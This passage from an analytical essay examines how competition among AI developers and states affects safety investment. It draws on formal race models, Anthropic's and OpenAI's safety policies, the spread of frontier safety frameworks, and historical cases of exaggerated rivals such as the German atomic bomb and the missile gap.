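So safety research is most likely to backfire between fairly cautious rivals. Very hostile rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, so making those systems safer reduces the danger immediately. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they have a larger one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They are writing about weapons, and they don't think sharing safety research is generally harmful.

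Competition may more commonly offset only part of a safety gain, as in Gan's model. Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager on a related model and found that a safety improvement could also increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions. One is that the improvement works equally well at every level of performance, and another concerns the exact formula that decides who wins. The group considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice.

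### What developers know about each other

A small gap can change developers' behaviour only if they know about it. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can be harmful, but they assumed that the team with the best performance always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck affect who wins.

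As in the earlier model, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead)),

where m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. With a performance lead of 0.05, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 2 and 62% of the time if m is 10. If m is extremely large, it practically always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

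Decisiveness (m) determines whether equally capable rivals cut corners on safety. Suppose two such states both choose full safety and their enmity is 0.9. Each has a half chance of winning, worth 1, and a half chance of losing to a safe rival, worth 0.1, so each can expect 0.55. If m is 10 and one state cuts its safety level to 0.95, it can expect about 0.63, so it gains by cutting. If m is 2, the same cut leaves it with just under 0.55, so it prefers to stay safe.

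Publishing everyone's capabilities therefore reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, but may lead states that turn out to be close to cut safety sharply. The harm from the second effect is larger in a decisive race, so secrecy is safer. When the race is less decisive, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and openness is safer. In the main example Emery-Xu and colleagues give, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer than openness once decisiveness rises above about 6.

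Secrecy is less helpful in an uncertain race because weak states don't know whether their rival is even weaker. They keep taking risks that they might have given up if they had known they were far behind.

This qualifies the earlier worry that public benchmarks make leaders less careful by revealing how close their rivals are. As long as luck matters a lot and a small lead has little effect on who wins, public rankings may do more good than harm. They would become more dangerous if AI systems sped up AI research so much that even a small lead was usually enough to win the race.

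Decisiveness can rise during a race, as it did during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent far more on development and later conducted the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

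A leader can also behave like a follower if it misjudges the gap. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress. The United States rushed to build its own, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues think the secrecy of South Africa's nuclear programme helped to avoid a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and a country can build missiles quickly without skipping safety work.

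### When the loser's safety also matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner deploys the technology, so only the winner's safety level affects the danger. They then let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. This makes the race more dangerous whether capabilities are public, private or unknown, for two reasons:

- Each state gets less benefit from its own caution. If it wins, it still depends partly on how careful the loser was, and if it loses, some of its caution has benefited the rival.
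- The loser is usually the less capable state, and less capable states tend to cut safety more. Their carelessness matters little if they never deploy anything, but a lot if they do.

These effects are worst in a decisive race, where the danger can be close to its maximum even when enmity is fairly low.

The second version seems closer to the AI industry, where both leaders and followers release their systems. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, point out that a losing developer's AI could also do serious harm. They contrast the public benefit of a dyke, which one country could build for everyone, with that of lower carbon emissions, which depend on what every country does. If AI safety is more like cutting emissions, each developer has an incentive to rely on the others' efforts.

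A careless follower can make the leader less careful even without threatening to overtake it, because the leader's caution then prevents a smaller share of the total danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state chooses a lower safety level when its rival cares less about avoiding disaster, because it has to respond to the rival's corner-cutting.

### Letting a rival go first

A company can also respond to a rival by waiting to see what happens to the rival's product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two identical firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for some of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market if its rival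 enters later.

Suppose a firm's system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs the firm 10, and private testing would reveal any problem. Releasing early then has an expected loss of 0.1 (0.9 in profit minus 1.0 in liability). If both firms release early, they share the market and the loss, so each expects to lose 0.05, and together they would do better by waiting.

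But a firm that waits risks losing customers to the other. Suppose there is also about an 86% chance that both systems are safe. The benefit of being first is then 0.86 multiplied by the extra market share it brings:

| First mover's market share | Benefit of being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
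| 70% | 0.17 | Both release early |

Choi and colleagues attribute the 60% case to fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, and each would wait if it were sure the other would too. But if each expects the other to release early, both will.

When private testing is unreliable, a firm has a reason to delay its release, because it can learn from its rival's. If the two systems are similar and the rival's turns out to be unsafe, the firm's own system probably is too. By waiting, the firm can learn this without having an accident of its own. One firm may then release early while the other watches, or each may wait for the other to go first.

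Similarity between the systems can increase either tendency. It makes the rival's experience more informative, which encourages waiting. It also means that if one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms are more likely to end up competing, which makes an early lead worth more.

The chance that a system is unsafe also matters. In one version, an unsafe system costs a firm as much as a safe one earns. As the chance of an unsafe system rises in that version, there is first a range where firms may release too early, then one where they may hold back more than would maximise their combined profit. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

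Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough damage, and early and later results matter about equally, society is better off when neither firm releases early. So when firms hold back more than would maximize their combined profit, that isn't necessarily bad for society.

The firms start level in this model, so it can't show how a leader reacts to a follower that is three months behind. The model also assumes that firms can't invest in making their systems safer and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. The second assumption doesn't fit open-weight models. Still, the model offers another explanation for why a company might delay a release. Besides being careful or slow, the company may be waiting for someone else to discover the problems first.

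### Telling the predictions apart

High enmity increases the danger in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model. If leading American developers reacted more strongly to a Chinese rival than to an equally close American one, that would therefore do little to show which model is right. A better test is how the leader and the follower behave when the follower catches up. If a smaller lead always means less safety, the leader should be least careful at that point. If capable and hostile followers gamble because they are behind, the follower's safeguards should improve once it catches up, and the leader should feel less need to hurry.

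The order of events could also help distinguish the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader cuts its own safety to stay ahead, and the follower never deploys anything. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower may deploy a poorly understood system, and the leader may rush because of it. Release dates and testing records might show whether the follower gambled before the leader rushed, although a leader that expected the gamble could rush first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, which fits the idea of a follower that gambles.

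If risk compensation occurred, a developer would release a previously withheld capability soon after a better safeguard became available. That alone wouldn't make the developer reckless, because safeguards are meant to let developers release systems once they are safe enough. Researchers would have to show that the total risk had stayed the same or risen.

If companies learn from their rivals, then after one company's AI system causes serious harm, companies with similar systems should test for longer or postpone their own releases, even if the accident has given them a chance to get ahead. A company concerned only with its position would be more likely to take that chance.

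The conditional view is harder to disprove than the simpler one because it allows a close follower to make the leader either more or less careful. Its supporters can explain more care by saying that hostility was low, and less care by saying that it was high. To test the view fairly, researchers would have to estimate hostility before looking at how the developers behaved, for example from what each company or government stands to lose if its rival wins.

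## The view that a careful follower raises the leader's standards

In the models above, the leader treats the follower mainly as a threat. Some people in the industry hope that a careful follower can also set an example that the leader feels pressure to match. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and has used the idea to explain why a company worried about AI should compete to build it.

### The case for a careful competitor

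Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-minded developer needs the most capable models for its research. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need them to prove it. Anthropic also thinks safety research isn't enough by itself, because someone has to learn how to build the results into real products quickly.

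Anthropic's plan for influencing other developers centred on its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy consists of if-then commitments. For example, if a model becomes capable of helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic must have stricter safeguards in place. When it released the third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped rivals would write similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or the basis for laws. It had also hoped to use evidence from its own models to persuade other companies and governments to act when AI reached a dangerous level.

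A careful developer can also show that a safeguard is affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on a set of protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable, and that some other companies now use similar classifiers against bioweapons. That doesn't show that those companies copied Anthropic, but its example made it harder for a rival to argue that such filters were impractical.

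Competitors can also criticise published policies. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly faulted the tests Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous skills in AI research. Such criticism could raise standards even if the critic mainly wants to embarrass a rival.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak found this argument unpersuasive and complained that the company hadn't explained how its actions would affect other labs or why they would pay attention to its safety research. Anthropic's later account partly answers him by describing how a policy could spread, but it gives little reason for a rival to copy a safeguard if doing so would mean losing customers or several months of progress.

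Anthropic has since made a promise that fits the view more directly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and the costs are comparable. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November 2026, so this is a leader's written promise to respond to a more careful follower. The cost condition limits the promise to safeguards that the follower has already shown to be cheap enough.

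### How close to the front

Leaders can ignore a careful developer that is far behind, and its research may not apply to their models. If a careful developer gets too close, it may become the rival that makes them hurry. Anthropic's position on this has changed.

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This restraint may have avoided some acceleration, but it could hardly have set an example for developers who didn't know about it.

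A commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online posting of the essay, said an Anthropic employee had told them, roughly, that the company wanted to be near the front so its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead, where it might worsen the race. The commenter found this plausible but worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly safety-minded, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

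Some critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff a similar impression, that the company would release only second-best models. But by mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on Epoch's index. The published essay contained no promise to stay behind. It said Anthropic should try hard not to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave careful researchers working on outdated systems.

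By 2026 the second concern had become much more prominent. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had used the need for frontier research to justify keeping up in 2023, and by 2026 it was also using that need to justify not pausing.

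### The spread of frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks offer the best available test of the race-to-the-top view, because they are public and dated. Anthropic was a follower when it published the first one in September 2023, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead on Epoch's index. OpenAI published its own framework three months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic says it plans to make public commitments of this kind |
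| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework; the UK government asks leading companies for their safety policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI describes its planned framework in a statement for the UK's AI summit |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in a beta version |
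| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Later in May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have published one |

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That is fair for OpenAI, whose framework is dated 18 December in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). It is a bit generous for Google DeepMind, which announced its version eight months after Anthropic's in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

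The order of events is consistent with imitation, but the companies also had other reasons to act when they did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of such frameworks to METR, which introduced it in 2023. Several companies could have adopted the idea from METR regardless of what Anthropic did.

Governments were also asking for safety policies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as the six that responded before the country's first AI summit. The government had asked about nine areas of safety, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause.

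OpenAI was preparing its own framework around the time of that summit. In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic's policy appeared, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team that would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, the company also described the coming framework in a document prepared for the summit. OpenAI may have moved quickly in response to Anthropic, or it may have been working on the policy already.

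Google DeepMind published its framework the week before the Seoul summit. One observer, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped the company had rushed to finish it in time and would soon publish a stronger version. If the company did rush, the summit influenced at least the framework's release date and perhaps its quality.

The later adopters are weaker evidence of imitation. All nine companies that published a framework after Google DeepMind are among the twenty that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to governments to publish one. They may have been keeping that promise rather than following Anthropic's example.

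Still, the summits don't rule out Anthropic's influence. The UK government noted in October 2023 that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into practice, and only Anthropic had published a complete framework by then. Officials could have taken an idea from METR and Anthropic and asked everyone else to adopt it. In that case, the race to the top would have worked through governments, as Anthropic had hoped, rather than through rivals copying each other directly. Williams and Freund also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Judging by the dates, I think Anthropic deserves some of the credit for how quickly OpenAI produced its framework and much of the credit for that framework's format, but less for the later spread of frameworks to other companies.

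Of the ways a careful follower might raise the leader's standards, regulation has advanced the furthest. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice contain similar requirements. Such laws apply to rivals whether or not those rivals care about Anthropic's example.

Developers mostly adopted the less demanding part of the idea. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

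The example also influenced only some followers. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, among them Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list.

Anthropic also hoped that models reaching dangerous capability levels would bring agreement about the risks, but by its own account this largely failed. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic added safeguards to its own models based on this ambiguous evidence, but the evidence wasn't enough to persuade the rest of the industry.

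### A model in which caution spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the view some formal support, although its main result counts against adding competitors. In its model, firms race to build AGI, and each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety work, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

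When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they devote more of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

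Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and whoever wins has a 12% chance of causing one. Winning then has an expected value of −32 (88 minus 120), and losing has one of −120. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if others are going to build it, joining the race with a one-in-three chance of winning raises the firm's expected value from −120 to about −91. It would join even if doing so raised the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 14%. A company that is sincerely worried about AI could therefore decide to join the race and make it more dangerous.

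The same example shows how a careful rival might help. Suppose the firm's only rival commits to enough safety work to cut the risk from its own AGI to 4%. Losing to that rival is then worth −40 instead of −120. Winning is now only 8 better than losing, down from 88, so the firm has much less reason to hurry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan also finds that other labs slow down somewhat when one holds back, though not enough to remove most of the danger.

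A commitment is credible only if rivals expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The February 2026 version dropped the pause commitment, which already allowed for exceptions if competitors were less careful. A rival had little reason to base its plans on that commitment. A law or a contract with penalties would be closer to the kind of commitment the model assumes.

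Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work, and above it they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

A cautious public project can sometimes reduce the risks of an AI race, even though it adds a competitor, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. In the invented example, this works only if the project has a real chance of winning, because firms gain nothing from the caution of a rival that is bound to lose. The project's caution must also outweigh the added risk from competition. Anthropic shares some of the aims of such a project, but it has to earn money and satisfy investors.

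### Does one more competitor matter?

Holden Karnofsky, who later led work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, argued in 2023 that a successful, careful AI company could help reduce the risk from AI. A critic objected online that a careful company at the frontier pressures the leader into developing AI faster and releasing it less carefully.

Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small. He argued that with many companies in the race, the leader would feel pressure whatever any one of them did, and that a careful company could bring large benefits. If one developer takes alignment more seriously than another, it could matter a lot which of them builds very capable AI first.

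The critic replied that few companies were in the race. OpenAI's and Anthropic's released products had practically no equals at the time, and Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a simpler version of GPT-4. The critic guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant extra features and brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

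These were guesses. Karnofsky questioned whether releasing products sooner speeds up AI progress. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, its research would have continued and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later. The critic thought early releases had a compounding effect, since they attracted investment and talent sooner and AI itself speeds up AI research.

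Karnofsky said he had been much more worried in mid-2022 about another competitor adding to the excitement over AI. By the time he wrote about careful companies in 2023, ChatGPT was out and he thought one more competitor could add much less, though he remained ambivalent.

Gan's results suggest how both could be partly right. In that model, a third lab adds much more danger than a fourth, and a fifth adds none. Anthropic could therefore have done real harm by entering when it had few competitors, but might achieve little by leaving now, when at least five other developers are close to the front. However, the labs in Gan's model are all alike, so it leaves out any good a more careful lab might do.

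### Money and regulation

The critic also expected a careful company to make it harder to slow AI development. Such a company needs investors and talented staff, and would struggle to attract either if it said too loudly that nobody should continue until AI was provably safe. The critic thought it might support some regulation but would oppose any rule that substantially slowed its current progress.

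Karnofsky answered that a rule that applies to everyone needn't hurt any particular company, and that established companies have often supported rules that slowed their industries. The critic doubted that a rule could affect everyone equally, because smaller developers would use the time to catch up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model supports Karnofsky on why companies might want such rules. Firms in a race may all like to be safer but be unable to risk it alone, so they may favor common rules.

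Anthropic's record so far fits neither prediction neatly. Amodei has called for developers to slow down together, which a company opposed to every serious slowdown would be unlikely to do. But Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic is right that it can't be safer unless its rivals are too, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its own argument required.

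Financial pressure alone may change how a careful company behaves. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the case that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A developer that started with other motives would then have to act much like one that wants to maximise profit. If it refused, it would lose the resources it needs to keep up, and might then lose its influence over the leader.

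A dispute in February 2026 shows how refusing a government demand can harm a developer and perhaps also benefit it. Anthropic declined to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that OpenAI signed a military deal at the end of the month. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. Anthropic's valuation reached about $800 billion that April, level with OpenAI's, so the refusal evidently didn't drive its investors away. But the immediate effect on OpenAI, its main rival, was to bring it a new contract rather than raise its standards.

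### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A follower could also make the leader safer by promising to drop out. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 charter because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

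In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that would rather help the leader than beat it has an enmity close to zero, so the leader can keep full safety even with a small lead. The leader could also use the follower's researchers and computing power for safety work. But the follower's promise to help will change the leader's behaviour in advance only if the leader believes it.

That would be difficult with the 2018 wording. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and every developer has reasons to consider itself the most careful. The charter doesn't cover several projects being close at the same time, as they are now. It also offers nothing to a leader that OpenAI considers careless, even though such a leader's conduct most needs to improve.

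OpenAI took the promise seriously enough to mention it later in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, alongside its cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. The new principles in Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) leave it out. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter was still on the company's website afterwards with the promise intact, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

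Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The 2018 promise would have required OpenAI to give up its chance of winning. Because the new principles would let it keep that chance, the leader would still have to wonder whether OpenAI would start racing again when the cooperation ended.

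## The view that leaders set their own pace and overstate their rivals

The views described so far all assume leaders respond to their followers. Sceptics think a leading company or country would develop AI at much the same speed even if its rivals were weaker. They think it mentions those rivals mainly to justify what it already wants to do.

American politicians and lobbyists often mention China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lobbyists used the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson think the United States has much less to gain from winning the race than such statements suggest.

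### The argument that the race isn't real

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line comparable to being the first country to put people on the Moon. A new military capability would give one side an advantage only until the other copied it. To make the advantage permanent, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should say so.

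Proponents of this view also argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up helps its followers speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Knowledge also leaks through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

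Some technologies spread to rivals more slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and manufacturing experience. The leading AI companies' advantage in computing power may be similarly hard to copy.

Being first is also worth less in a market with weak network effects. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone system does, and this can lock customers in. AI users can switch to another model fairly easily, and many care as much about price or speed as about capability. Arbel and Tokson admit strong arguments on both sides about whether any company can build a lasting advantage.

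These arguments are more convincing against the idea of a permanent winner than against everyday competitive pressure. If customers can switch easily, a company can lose them quickly by delaying a model for a month. A leader whose knowledge leaks after four months still gets four months of extra sales. In Gan's model, sharing stops labs from racing only if it is immediate.

The biggest exception would be a lead that grows because AI helps build its successors. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. But they wrote in May 2026, and their case is weaker if Amodei is right about what has sped up progress since then.

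### Pressure or excuse?

Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can harm safety either by putting real pressure on developers or by giving careless ones "a convenient alibi". Real pressure is hard to tell from an excuse while the rival is a serious competitor, but easier if the rival turns out to be weak. A leader that was responding to the rival would then probably slow down, while one that was using it as an excuse would probably carry on. The United States twice found out in the mid-20th century that a rival was weak.

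### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project and peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable and as aware of the possibilities as American ones. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also self-serving, because it helped Compton argue for a faster American programme.

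The German army gave up uranium research early in 1942 to focus on projects that could produce results during the war. By June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, was convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile. Many accounts say that Germany dropped its bomb programme that year, but *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that it never had one. German physicists studied reactors and never properly worked out how a bomb would function. Their project cost about 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate), while the American one cost about $2 billion. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists did try, within their limited resources, but he agrees that the state never attempted an industrial programme.

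The Allies had some reason to suspect this early on. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. The physicist Rudolf Peierls studied these journals in Britain in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no significant progress, and told the Americans.

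General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he refused to rely on that conclusion until someone had explained away the remaining signs of danger, such as reports that Germany had enough raw material. By June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first American test, Allied investigators who had searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

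Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, for this reason. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

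Fear of Germany explains why the United States hurried in 1942 much better than it explains why work on the bomb continued in 1945. The sceptical view therefore fits the later years well but the early ones badly, because fear of a rival that was barely trying did speed up the leader. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, guesses that the scientists' mistake about Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

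### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". They thought that by about 1961 the Soviets might have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack and prevent the United States from retaliating.

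The Soviet missile worked, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The historian Tim Naftali said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared the Americans would take advantage.

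American estimates varied widely, according to the 1961 document and two later histories, the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and an essay by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 by 1960 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 by 1960 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
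| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 launchers at the time |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs in 1961. The United States had deployed its first in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer than its rival, so it led the whole time.

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers and stood to gain most from them, because a larger Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed missile gap against the government in the 1960 election. The estimates were also easy to misread because, until January 1960, the figures the Defense Department gave Congress described how many missiles the Soviets could build rather than how many they probably would.

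The Americans would have struggled to learn the truth much sooner, because showing that there were no hidden missiles meant photographing every area where the Soviets might have put them. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* says that spying and photographs from U-2 planes had already disproved the missile gap before the 1960 election. Bird and Bird, whose account is more detailed and more convincing on this point, say that the U-2 never covered most of the possible sites, and that satellites and a Soviet informant settled the question in the summer of 1961. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, had produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights.

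By then the shock of 1957 had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes. Bird and Bird credit the new information with providing a basis for reorganising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, but President Kennedy continued to support the new Minuteman missile. In a secretly recorded conversation, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" of the gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

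### How far the two cases generalise

These decisions are easier to criticise in hindsight. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify an urgent programme, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Naftali makes a similar point about missiles, asking how a president without good intelligence could safely tell the public that the Soviets were bluffing.

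Countries also underestimate their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets, helped by spies, built one only four years after the war. Belfield says he chose the two cases as warnings and doesn't claim that false races are more common than real ones. The cases show that a leader can race against a rival that isn't racing, and may keep racing after discovering its mistake.

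### Real and perceived followers

In both cases a weak rival had a large influence because the leader believed it was strong. Conversely, a strong follower has no influence on a leader that hasn't noticed it. Sceptics could therefore be right that leaders overstate their rivals but wrong that the rivals hardly affect them. If an AI company sincerely believes that a competitor is a month behind, it may shorten its testing even if the true gap is a year.

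If leaders overstate their rivals, better information about followers can improve safety, at least when it shows that the followers are far behind. It can backfire if it shows that a rival is close, as in some of the information models described earlier. Belfield suggests watching where computing power is located and how it is used, how much governments are spending, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing.

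The Air Force had a conflict of interest in estimating the Soviet missile threat, and it judged the threat poorly. An AI company that wants to move faster has a similar conflict when it estimates a rival's progress. The history therefore suggests that independent measurements are more reliable than the company's own.

But information helps only if the leader is prepared to act on it. Groves demanded a certainty that he could hardly have reached before Germany's defeat. A developer could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what evidence about its rivals it would need to see before slowing down.

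### Are today's rivals imaginary?

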